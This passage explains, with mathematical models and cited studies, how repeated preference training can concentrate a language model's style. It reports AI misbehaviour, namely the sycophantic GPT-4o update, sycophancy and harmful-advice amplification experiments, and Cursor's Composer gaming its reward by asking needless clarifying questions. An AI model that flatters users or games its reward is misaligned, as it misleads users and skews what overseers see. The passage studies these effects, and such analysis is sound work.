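When a style disappears altogether, new ratings can't show that people have come to prefer it. The reward model's score for that style then depends on old comparisons or on other features of the text. The developer might keep using bullets long after most people had stopped liking them. One round of training with a very small β can nearly eliminate a style.

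Ratings of single answers can also have the same problem as film clicks. If a developer adds up the thumbs-up for each style, a common style will get more just because people see it more often. The developer can avoid this by using the proportion of ratings that are favourable, but that proportion will still be uncertain for a rare style.

Weighting can't recover ratings that nobody gave, so a developer who wants to know whether people would now prefer a missing style has to show it to them. The developer could ask the model for a bulleted answer and a prose answer to the same request. Reserving 100 of the 1,000 comparisons for such pairs would provide about as much evidence as when the model used prose in 5% of its answers.

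Developers can also collect ratings of answers from several models, since one may still use a style that another has dropped. Lambert notes that some popular datasets pool answers in this way. This helps only if the other models haven't dropped the same styles. Human-written answers, such as those in SHP, can also supply the missing styles. Because comparisons of the current model's own answers make better training material, developers may do best to use mostly those and add a smaller number from other sources.

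## What does theory predict when training is repeated?

If tastes are fixed and data is unlimited, repeated training increases concentration, but the best-liked style wins regardless of what happened early on. Early luck matters more when people like several styles equally, when each round uses a small sample, or when tastes change in response to the model.

### Copying what people pick

The JourneyDB dataset collects pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge, and developers can use it to train new models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when this cycle repeats. In each round, the current model produces a pool of K outputs, a person picks one, and the next model learns to reproduce only the picks. The chance of picking an output is proportional to exp(reward), which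 for pools of two is the Bradley-Terry rule.

Suppose the pools contain two outputs and people choose style A over style B 60% of the time. If A's share is s, both outputs use A with probability s², and the pair is mixed with probability 2s(1 − s). The next model's share of A is therefore

s² + 2s(1 − s) × 0.6 = s + 0.2 × s(1 − s)

Starting from 50%, A's share rises to 55%, 60% and 65% in three rounds. It reaches 89% after ten rounds and continues toward 100%. The left-hand side is the formula from van de Rijt's experiment with limited exposure, because when both outputs in a pair are A, the next model always gets another A to copy. But A gains only if more than half of people prefer it, and then it gains however rare it is. If A started at 1%, it would overtake B after 25 rounds.

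Larger pools speed this up. In a very large pool, A makes up a proportion s of the outputs, so one round gives

new share ∝ current share × exp(reward)

and T rounds give

share after T rounds ∝ starting share × exp(T × reward)

The formula for one round of preference training has exp(reward/β) in the same place, so T rounds of picking from very large pools have the same effect as one such round with β = 1/T. With a 60% preference for A, ten rounds of picking raise A's share from 50% to 98%, as does one round of preference training with β = 0.1. At the usual values of β, one round of preference training can concentrate outputs as much as 10 to 100 rounds of picking.

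Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any pool size of two or more, only outputs with the highest reward survive in the long run. This resembles an urn with γ = 1 and one better colour, where the better colour eventually wins. Repeated training reaches that result much faster because each round replaces everything in the urn, so old balls don't slow the better colour's growth.

They also ran the process on an image model, with an image classifier standing in for people. When the classifier rewarded pictures that looked like airplanes, airplanes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. In another test, it rewarded any picture that it could classify confidently. The ten kinds of picture then became increasingly unequal in number, although the reward wasn't designed to favour any of them, presumably because some are easier to recognise. A style could become more common in the same way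 if it happened to accompany something people wanted.

Adding data from a fixed reference to every round limits concentration. Suppose the reference uses A and B equally and supplies half of each round's data, and the rest are picks from pairs with a 60% preference for A. A's share then settles at about 55%. If the reference supplies only 10%, A's share settles at about 79%. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move from the reference, but only when picks make up less than 1/K of the data, where K is the pool size (a quarter for pools of four). In their image experiment, training on a mixture that was one-third picks kept the ten kinds of picture roughly equally common.

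### Starting again from the same model

The outcome of repeated preference training depends on whether the developer updates the reference model after each round or returns to the original one. The table shows A's share when β is 1, 60% of people prefer A, and A starts at 30%.

| Round | Previous round's model as reference | Original model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 49% | 39% |
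| 3 | 59% | 39% |
| 10 | 96% | 39% |

When the developer starts each round from the original model, the result doesn't change after the first round, because it depends only on the reference share, the reward and β. New ratings don't change the reward if tastes are fixed. Extra rounds can make the reward model more accurate, but that isn't cumulative advantage.

Early accidents have no lasting effect under either method when data are unlimited. If an accident cuts A's share from 50% to 40% in the model that copies picks from pairs, the share returns to 50% in about two rounds and A still wins.

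### Divided tastes

A 60% preference for A can mean that each person chooses A 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. With pools of two, both cases give the same result, and A displaces B. With larger pools, B can persist in the second case.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of people with different fixed tastes. If the pools are very large, every pool contains both styles, so 60% of the picks are A and 40% are B in every round, and the shares stay at those levels. More generally, the paper proves that the final shares approach each group's share of the picks as the groups' tastes become more distinct.

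Smaller pools favour the majority. If people always choose their favourite when it is available, A's share settles at 80% with pools of three and 68% with pools of four. When B has almost disappeared, each round multiplies its share by about the minority's proportion times the pool size, K. A 40% minority can therefore keep its style from disappearing with pools of three (0.4 × 3 = 1.2) but not with pools of two (0.4 × 2 = 0.8).

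In experiments, minority preferences survived less well than the large-pool theory predicts. Falahati and colleagues trained an image model on picks that followed two competing preferences, then measured the entropy of its pictures across ten classes, which is higher when the pictures are spread more evenly. Entropy was 1.10 when half of the picks followed each preference and 0.79 when the split was 60–40. With a 70–30 split it was 0.04, about the same as with a single preference, so the minority preference had almost no influence on the final mixture even though 30% of the picks followed it.

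### Losing a style by chance

If two styles tie for the highest reward, selection favours neither, so the ratio between their shares stays the same. Styles that start at 30% and 10% finish at 75% and 25% once all the others have disappeared. With unlimited data, every run with the same starting shares would end the same way. When each round uses a limited number of outputs, chance also affects the result.

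A style with share p is missing from a random sample of M outputs with probability

(1 − p)^M

A style with a 1% share of outputs has about a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 100. If the next model learns only from that sample and can't produce anything it didn't see there, the style is permanently lost. With a sample of 1,000, the chance that the style is missing falls to about one in 23,000.

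Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that this process is the same as the Wright-Fisher model from population genetics, in which each generation is a random sample of the previous one. A style's expected share stays the same from round to round, but random changes accumulate, and a share that reaches zero can't recover. One of several equally liked styles eventually takes over, and each style's chance of being the one that does equals its starting share.

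This kind of takeover is usually slow. The standard Wright-Fisher formula implies that if two styles start at 50% each, one would replace the other after an average of about 139 rounds with 100 outputs per round, or about 14,000 rounds with 10,000 outputs per round. Over a realistic number of rounds, chance is therefore much more likely to remove rare styles than to make one common style replace another.

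When samples are small, chance can also remove a style that most people prefer and lock in a worse one, even if tastes never change. Suppose 60% of people prefer style A, but it makes up only 1% of outputs at first, and each new model learns from 100 picks, each between two outputs. A common approximation from population genetics implies that A disappears permanently in about two thirds of runs and usually takes over in the rest. With 1,000 picks per round, it disappears in about 2% of runs.

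Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the theory of chance loss on trained models, without any selection by people. The simplest were trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Le trained each new model on 30,000 words and punctuation marks generated by the previous one. After 12 rounds, about four in five rare words had disappeared. The Wright-Fisher calculation predicted the surviving fraction to within 0.03 at every stage. When 10% of the data in each round was fresh human text, about half the rare words survived.

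The calculation was less accurate for OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model. After ten rounds of training on its own output, 59% of the rare words remained, compared with a predicted 33%. Le had started each round from the original pretrained model, which probably supplied words missing from the latest sample. A style missing from one batch of data may return in the same way, so it is lost permanently only if no part of the process preserves it.

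### Replacing old data or keeping it

The models described so far learn only from the latest data. If developers instead add new picks to all the earlier data, the process becomes much more like Pólya's urn. When people like two styles equally, each round adds outputs in roughly the current proportions, so the shares settle at a random split instead of drifting until one style takes over.

The majority's preference still prevails eventually, but keeping old data makes this take far longer. In the next table, 60% of people prefer A, and people pick one item from each pair. The initial data is half A and contains as many items as people pick in one round.

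| Round | A's share if new data replaces old | A's share if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 53% |
| 3 | 65% | 55% |
| 10 | 89% | 60% |

A passes 90% in the eleventh round if each new batch replaces the old data, but only after about 90,000 rounds if the batches accumulate, because each batch is then a smaller fraction of the total than the last. Keeping old data protects minority styles, but it also makes chance imbalances last longer. If A starts at 40% by chance, it takes about ten rounds to reach 50% with accumulation, compared with about two with replacement.

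*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a rule that keeps the outputs closest to a target. Variety fell quickly when new data replaced old. When data accumulated, variety fell rapidly at first and then declined slowly over a long period. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves that, for simple linear models trained without selection, error grows steadily under replacement but stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates. Accumulation is therefore a weaker safeguard against selection than against random error.

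Whether accumulation or replacement is the more realistic assumption depends on the kind of training. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that accumulation is the better assumption for text collected from the web, because the existing text is not deleted after a model is trained on it. Preference training may be closer to replacement, because developers have reason to rely on recent comparisons.

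### When tastes follow the model

Changing tastes can make the outcome depend on history even with unlimited data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds one step to Ferbach and colleagues' model. After each round, people's tastes move toward the most common features in the new model's outputs.

In a simple version with very large pools and two styles that start out equally good, tastes adjust fully after every round. The reward gap in favour of A is 2s − 1, where s is A's share of the outputs. When A has 55% of the outputs, the gap is 0.1 and 52.5% of people prefer A. Its share rises to 57% and then 61%, and it passes 90% in the seventh round. If A starts at 45% instead, B wins in the same way, so a small early lead decides which style people eventually prefer.

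A lasting preference for B would make it harder for A to keep growing. Suppose 60% of people would choose B if both styles were equally common, which gives B a reward advantage of 0.41. A then grows only if 2s − 1 exceeds 0.41, so it needs more than about 70% of the outputs. Below that share, B recovers. As in the urns with γ above 1, a worse style can win if its lead is large enough.

Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any output with distinct features can become the permanent winner if it starts far enough ahead. They call this an "initial advantage" in their abstract, but their proof requires the output to start with more than three quarters of the total and people's tastes to be close to its features already. A smaller lead can be enough, as the example with 55% shows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

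Wei and colleagues also prove that, with enough reference data, the system approaches the same outcome from every starting point. In the two-style example without a lasting preference, a balanced reference has to supply more than a third of each round's data for the shares to return to 50% whichever style leads at first. How much reference data a real system would need depends on how strongly exposure changes people's preferences, which Wei and colleagues assume rather than measure.

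### The Alignment Game

Developers and users may want different things from a model. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the researchers who studied divided tastes, models repeated training in two stages. First, the model's owner picks outputs according to one fixed reward, and the next model copies them. The public then picks from the new model's outputs according to another fixed reward, and these picks join a growing public dataset.

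The paper presents three long-run results. If the owner and the public have the same favourites, only those survive. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they have none in common, the owner's favourites survive, and the public can only choose among them. The researchers attribute the last result to the owner's advantage in going first.

These results don't all follow from the equations that define the process. In those equations, the next model's shares equal the current shares multiplied by a factor that depends only on the owner's reward. The public's picks enter the dataset, but the equations then treat the owner's next pool as a sample from the model, so those picks never affect a later model. Suppose the owner likes bullets and tables equally and the public prefers tables. According to the second result, tables should take over, but under the equations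 the ratio of bullets to tables never changes.

One way to give the public some influence is to draw the owner's next pool from the public's picks. With very large pools, the result is

share after T rounds ∝ starting share × exp(T × (owner's reward + public's reward))

The two rewards add up to the same total in either order, so going first brings no advantage. Suppose the owner's reward is 1 for prose and 0.8 for bullets, and the public's is 0 for prose and 1 for bullets. Bullets win by 1.8 to 1, although the owner prefers prose. An owner could still control the outcome by refusing to train on any bulleted answers, but that power comes from the veto and doesn't depend on the order.

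The paper's experiments don't settle the matter. The first, a simulation with points on a plane, followed a different rule from the equations because the program added the public's picks to the training data. The second used GPT-2, an early language model, with an owner and a public that preferred answers of different lengths. When their preferences conflicted, answers settled at around four words. The text gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words, but the results caption gives it as three to four, so the outcome supports the owner's dominance only if the caption is right.

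The theory also assumes fixed rewards and perfect copying. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that tastes and outputs could change together, and in Wei and colleagues' model this can create several possible winners. Imperfect copying could speed up or slow the loss of variety. Le's OPT-125m models initially lost more rare words than expected under perfect copying, but later kept more than expected because of what the model had learned in pretraining.

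The paper's impossibility theorem concerns three properties that a process might have when the owner and the public have different favourites:

- **Coverage:** the owner's and the public's separate favourites both keep some share of the outputs.
- **Equal influence:** swapping the owner's and the public's rewards doesn't change the outcome.
- **Independence of the starting point:** the final shares are the same wherever the process starts, provided that every output is possible at first.

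According to the abstract, no repeated process based on Bradley-Terry choices can have all three properties. This is true of the process in the equations, but only because the public has no influence on the model, and the general claim is too broad. Suppose a coin toss before each pick decides whether the owner or the public chooses from a very large pool. If there are two styles, and the owner and the public prefer different ones equally strongly, each style ends up at 50% as long as both are present at the start. That process has all three properties, and it is a special case of the one in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*.

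## Has repeated training amplified styles in practice?

In laboratory experiments, repeated training has made some traits grow from round to round, and developers have reported model habits that spread across several versions of a product. The evidence that users' ratings caused this growth is much weaker, partly because the laboratory experiments involved no user votes. In the products, developers changed the data and rewards between rounds, so it is hard to tell how much a style's earlier popularity mattered.

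### Copying a trait

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models an unusual trait, then trained a series of models on their predecessors' outputs. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) The seven traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, harmful advice, pessimism about the chipmaker Nvidia's shares, and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily).

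In each experiment, the researchers trained a seed model on a small set of examples of one trait. The seed model generated the training data for the next model, which generated the data for the one after it, and so on. In each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the new model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers counted a run as amplification if any model from the fourth round onwards scored at least 15 points above the seed model. They chose 15 because smaller differences could be noise in the scoring.

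Two of the three training methods involve only copying. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers to users' questions. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learns from free-form documents that the previous model wrote. Each round normally restarted from the same original model, so only the data could carry the trait forward. Under both methods, traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough data, bliss lasted for 20 rounds without growing. Document training amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%.

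Most of these cases involved very little data. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed model was trained on 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth round. Bliss stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 examples per round. These results fit the theory of copying without selection, in which shares can drift when samples are small.

The researchers then repeated the supervised runs that had shown amplification, starting each from the same seed model as before and changing only the computer's random choices. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 repeats, including 20 of 30 for hopelessness in the standard set-up, 5 of 40 for sycophancy and 0 of 20 for superstitious optimism. These results show history dependence, since identical seed models led to different outcomes. When the researchers retrained the seed model too, only 1 of 170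 repeats showed amplification. The effect is less fragile than this figure suggests, because many of the retrained seed models had never acquired the trait.

### Always preferring the newer model

The third method was DPO, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. For each request, the previous round's model wrote the preferred answer and the original model wrote the rejected one. A fixed rule assigned these labels, and no person or reward model compared the answers. In the main version, each round continued training the previous round's model and used it as the reference model.

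This rule can favour a trait even if nobody likes it. Suppose the original model sounds superstitious in 10% of its answers and the newer model does so in 20%. When only one answer in a pair sounds superstitious, that answer comes from the newer model 69% of the time. DPO treats this as a 69% majority for superstition, and the majority grows as the newer model moves further from the original. The rule has much the same effect as the assumption in Wei and colleagues' theory that users' tastes follow the model's outputs.

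Roe and colleagues tested four traits this way on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice barely grew. Superstitious optimism grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round. The models' scores in the first rounds were very close to the original model's, so a difference too small for the scoring to detect was enough to start the growth. They did not test sycophancy with DPO, although they consider it a likely candidate for amplification in real products.

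When each round restarted from the original model, amplification mostly vanished. It persisted only when a large dataset was combined with a constant learning rate, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second round. Roe and colleagues recommend restarting as a safeguard.

Restarting may protect less well when each round of training is heavier. In theory, restarting stops growth if the ratings stay the same, but here the comparisons favoured the trait more strongly whenever the newer model showed more of it. In the example with 10% and 20%, the formula for one round of training with β at 0.1 implies that even a restarted model would sound superstitious in more than 99% of its answers. The real models stopped far short of that, probably because most rounds used at most 160 pairs and went through them only once. Restarting therefore discarded several rounds of small changes that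 one more light round could not rebuild.

Starting each round of training from the last model was not enough by itself to cause amplification. When the researchers did this with document training, no trait grew significantly. The cases where traits grew reliably combined continued training with comparisons that always favoured the newer model.

Amplification often damaged the text. After supervised training, the most superstitious model mostly repeated lucky emojis, and some hopeless models repeated the same apology. The DPO models generally stayed coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. Coherence fell sharply in three runs with a small β and many pairs. In the other runs where superstitious optimism grew, the range of likely next words widened, so a model can adopt one tone almost everywhere and still vary its wording. Users would presumably reject an answer made of emojis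 but have less reason to reject a fluent one with a slightly stronger tone.

### Clicks on suggested questions

Real users supplied the feedback at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. *ICEBREAKER for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests questions for starting a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, and about 20% of those who open it leave without asking anything.

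The researchers measured lexical diversity by counting distinct keywords in the suggestions, and semantic diversity by counting distinct topics. Utility is the average improvement in the score that the company's ranking model gives the suggestions, compared with a simple baseline. These are the results for Doubao1.5-Lite, one of two models they tested:

| Training | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity | Utility |
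|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.97 | 5.59 | +0.44 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then plain DPO on user interactions | 12.94 | 2.37 | +0.52 |
| IceBreaker | 28.83 | 5.28 | +0.80 |

Plain DPO removed more than half of the variety for a small gain in utility. It also roughly halved both kinds of diversity on the other model, Qwen2.5-7B. This concentration comes from preference training and doesn't require feedback between rounds.

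IceBreaker largely restored the variety by rewarding suggestions that differ from others in the same list. It also trained on comparisons in which the rejected list was less varied but about equally useful. When the rejected lists were worse only in usefulness, lexical diversity was 15.18 and semantic diversity was 2.94.

The diversity reward needed outside data as well. IceBreaker's preference data also included suggestions from a separate "teacher" model, and without them, lexical diversity fell to 16.12 and semantic diversity to 3.20. These suggestions seem to have worked like the fixed reference data in theories of repeated training.

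Users clicked more even though the suggestions were narrower. In a test lasting more than a month, the click rate rose by 5.6% with plain DPO, compared with 0.7% after supervised fine-tuning alone. It rose by 9.4% with IceBreaker, so the narrowing was not necessary for attracting clicks. The paper's results table gives these gains per thousand (56.41, 6.97 and 94.25), but the abstract prints the last figure as a percentage, which makes the gain look ten times as large.

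ByteDance also repeats the process as new user data arrives. Zheng and colleagues compared models trained on data from three periods:

| Training data | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30.76 | 6.25 | +0.40 |
| Middle | 30.82 | 6.14 | +0.70 |
| Latest | 28.83 | 5.28 | +0.80 |

Utility rose while semantic diversity fell by about 16%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the fall to the current ranking model, which they say increasingly emphasises a narrower set of high-scoring interests. If that model learns from clicks on the suggestions users see, early favourites could be shown more often and then get more clicks.

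The comparison can't show that this happened. Users' interests may have changed between the periods, and lexical diversity rose slightly before it fell. Part of the rise in utility also comes from using the latest ranking model to score all three versions. A better test would show some users a random selection of suggestions throughout and train a second model only on their clicks. If the second model's suggestions stayed varied while the first model's narrowed, exposure would be the likely cause.

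The utility figures are also less reliable than the diversity figures. Across several comparisons, the paper reports the same diversity for the full system but utility ranging from +0.35 to +0.80.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta has published a much longer record of repeated training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind user-created AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each version learned partly from conversations with earlier ones, but Meta restarted from its general-purpose Llama 3.1 model each time. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which answers were more engaging.

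Meta tested new versions by giving them to randomly chosen users and comparing those users with others who kept the current version. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, a measure of how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, the amount of activity among people who used them. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved both measures. In their results table, only six did, because breadth fell slightly with version 8, although that fall could easily be chance.

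They did not report an overall measure of variety, but they tracked several features of the answers:

| Version | Average length (word fragments) | Answers with lists | Answers with emojis | Answers with positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.2 | 3.9% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| 5 | 58.7 | 7.1% | 20.5% | 54.1% |
| 8 | 67.8 | 1.2% | 22.7% | 63.0% |
| 11 | 50.8 | 7.6% | 15.9% | not reported |
| 14 | 40.6 | 13.2% | not reported | not reported |

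None of these features shows runaway growth. Lists became more common overall, emojis became less common, and answers grew longer and then shorter. Positive sentiment rose fairly steadily, but about half of the increase came before the public launch in July 2024, when Meta was still relying mainly on internal testing. Nie and colleagues describe a sharp rise in emojis in versions 11 and 12, but their table gives 15.9% and 16.7% for those versions, compared with 20.2% for version 10.

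Meta took several steps to prevent narrowing. The developers left out comparisons between answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, and they checked whether particular phrases were more common in the preferred answers. They also limited each character to 3% of the training conversations, however popular it was. When the model began to overuse "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", they cut repetitive phrases from the training data and reduced their frequency in users' conversations by 60%. The record therefore shows that developers can repeat training many times without one obvious style taking over, but not what would happen without such measures.

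New comparisons also limited the influence of old ones. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on about 73% of comparisons from the latest batch in that data, but on only 56–58% from the next three batches. Guessing would get 50%. These figures are for comparisons of answers in existing conversations. An accident in an early batch would probably have had less effect as the developers added new data.

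One experiment suggests how a style could persist even when developers restart from the original model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward the emojis directly. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the earlier turns of the conversations used in training, because language models tend to imitate the style of earlier text. Some of those turns came from previous versions of the model, so a style's past use could increase its future use without any new ratings. The reward model might also have given higher scores to an excited tone that tends to come with emojis. Comparing the same training with and without emojis in the earlier turns would separate the two explanations.

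Nie and colleagues found that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was likely to be saying goodbye or flattering them. A reward model trained on those reactions could learn to favour flattery, so Meta used predicted thumbs-up reactions only to help select example answers, not as a direct reward.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that gave users' ratings a more direct role in training. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

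OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not test how much the ratings contributed on their own. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users may give a thumbs-up to an answer that pleases them even if it is bad advice.

Users' approval influenced the update twice, first in training and then in the decision to release it. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the model. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had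 also raised concerns but lost the argument when tests showed that users kept coming back.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The episode shows that users' ratings can help push a widely used model towards a style its developer doesn't want. It is weak evidence of cumulative advantage, because the shift came with a single update that changed the reward. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so feedback between rounds was possible. But neither account provides evidence that earlier flattery had made users rate later flattery more highly.

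The rollback doesn't by itself rule out lock-in, because people at OpenAI decided on it after examining user feedback, and it didn't come from further training on new ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so nobody knows whether later ratings would have corrected the problem. But there is no sign of history dependence, since another training run with the same rewards would probably have produced a sycophantic model too.

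OpenAI reversed the change easily because it still had the old model. A gradual change over many updates would be harder to notice, and the last version without the unwanted style might be too old to restore. Developers may also have a commercial reason to keep a style that makes users return. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the *New York Times* investigation, asks whether making ChatGPT safer would hold back OpenAI's growth.

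### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a less serious habit that had spread across several models. It reported that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Later models also mentioned gremlins, trolls and raccoons unusually often.

OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, these mentions became more common in Nerdy answers and increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality.

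The model's outputs then became examples for further training. OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop in which rewarding answers that contain the habit makes the model produce it more often, and training on those outputs strengthens it again. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model still used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the words.

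Of the product cases, the goblin habit is the closest to cumulative advantage, because being common earlier probably made it more common later. But it began with a reward that OpenAI had designed, not with user votes. The increase in GPT-5.5 is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI doesn't specify how much came from reused answers and how much from the old reward. Training two copies of the model without that reward, one with the goblin examples and one without, would show how far the reused answers could sustain the habit.

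### Updates every few hours

Some developers now update their models from user feedback almost continually. The coding tool Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests code as people type. The company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect users' responses for the next round. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, but users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The model had become more selective, yet the total number of accepted suggestions was almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming both versions had the same number of chances to make them.

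Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each round, it collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, trains the model on them and checks it for faults before release. In tests with users, the method increased the share of edits that stayed in people's code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

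The process also produced an unwanted habit. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some of these questions were useful, but the reward always favoured asking more. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. They write that the number of edits would otherwise have fallen steeply.

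Fewer edits meant less evidence about whether people wanted them, as with films that a recommender rarely shows. The habit was self-sustaining, since more feedback of the same kind would not have stopped the drift. It was not locked in, however, because a flaw in the reward caused it and another run would probably have gone the same way.

Frequent updates don't always cause such problems. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tested several training methods over two rounds, with a computer program simulating the user. In the second round, the program responded to answers from the model trained in the first. Every method improved performance on a fixed test in both rounds. But two rounds leave little time for small preferences to build up, and a model can improve on such a test whether or not its style becomes more uniform.

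## Do users come to prefer what models already produce?

Chatbots change people's habits, including the words people use when no chatbot is involved. There is much less evidence that people give higher ratings to the styles they are used to, and some of the best evidence points the other way.

In the music market, social influence worked through download counts, which showed later listeners what earlier ones had chosen. The closest match in preference training is a change in users' taste. If people grow to like the styles they see often, a model trained on early users' ratings passes those users' preferences on to later users, who then supply the next ratings. Wei and colleagues' theory of permanent early leads assumes that users' tastes change in this way.

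### Liking the familiar

In more than 100 experiments, people have tended to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, but unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not. If styles work the same way, repetition would help a style that people find acceptable more than one they dislike.

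*Headlines win elections* notes that the positive effect of repetition on liking is usually reliable after about 10 presentations but can reverse for some kinds of material, especially after 30 or more. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a common explanation, in which people first enjoy learning that something is harmless and later get bored with it. Boredom may come sooner with simple things, such as a stock phrase, which a regular chatbot user could easily see 30 times in a week.

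Even a small exposure effect could matter, because training enlarges small majorities. Suppose two styles would be equally popular if people saw both equally often, and A's reward advantage is k times the difference between the styles' shares. The developer starts each round from an original model that uses both styles equally. If A has share s in one round, then in the next

new share / (1 − new share) = exp(k × (2s − 1) / β)

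Near an even split, a lead of one percentage point becomes a lead of k/(2β) points, so it grows if k is greater than 2β. If β is 0.1, k has to exceed 0.2, which means a model that used only A would have to lead more than about 55% of people to prefer A. If β is 1, the figure is about 88%. So restarting from the original model doesn't stop a lead from growing when tastes move this much.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

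*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a similar loop for beliefs, in which one AI system and N − 1 users all try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps making noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's current estimate, while the AI learns its estimate from the users. λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth.

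The trouble comes from counting the same guess twice. Suppose a user thinks a number is about 12. The AI learns this from her and later gives her "probably about 12" as its answer. She treats this as a second opinion and becomes more confident, although it was partly based on her own guess. The AI then learns from her increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

One unit of confidence in the AI's estimate adds λ₂ units to each user's confidence, and each of the N − 1 users passes λ₁ times that amount back. The original unit therefore returns as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The threshold is

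(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Below the threshold, the echoes fade and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. Above it, the echoes of early measurements grow exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the new evidence never outweighs them. With N = 101, meaning 100 users, trust of 0.1 in each direction puts the group exactly at the threshold. With trust of 0.2, each unit of confidence comes back as four. In 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1, every group settled on a false value.

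The final belief depends on early measurement errors, which is a strong form of history dependence. But the theorem implies only that the group will almost certainly miss the exact value, and it could miss by very little. If 100 users' first measurements have a typical error of 10 and count equally, their average will typically be off by only about 1.

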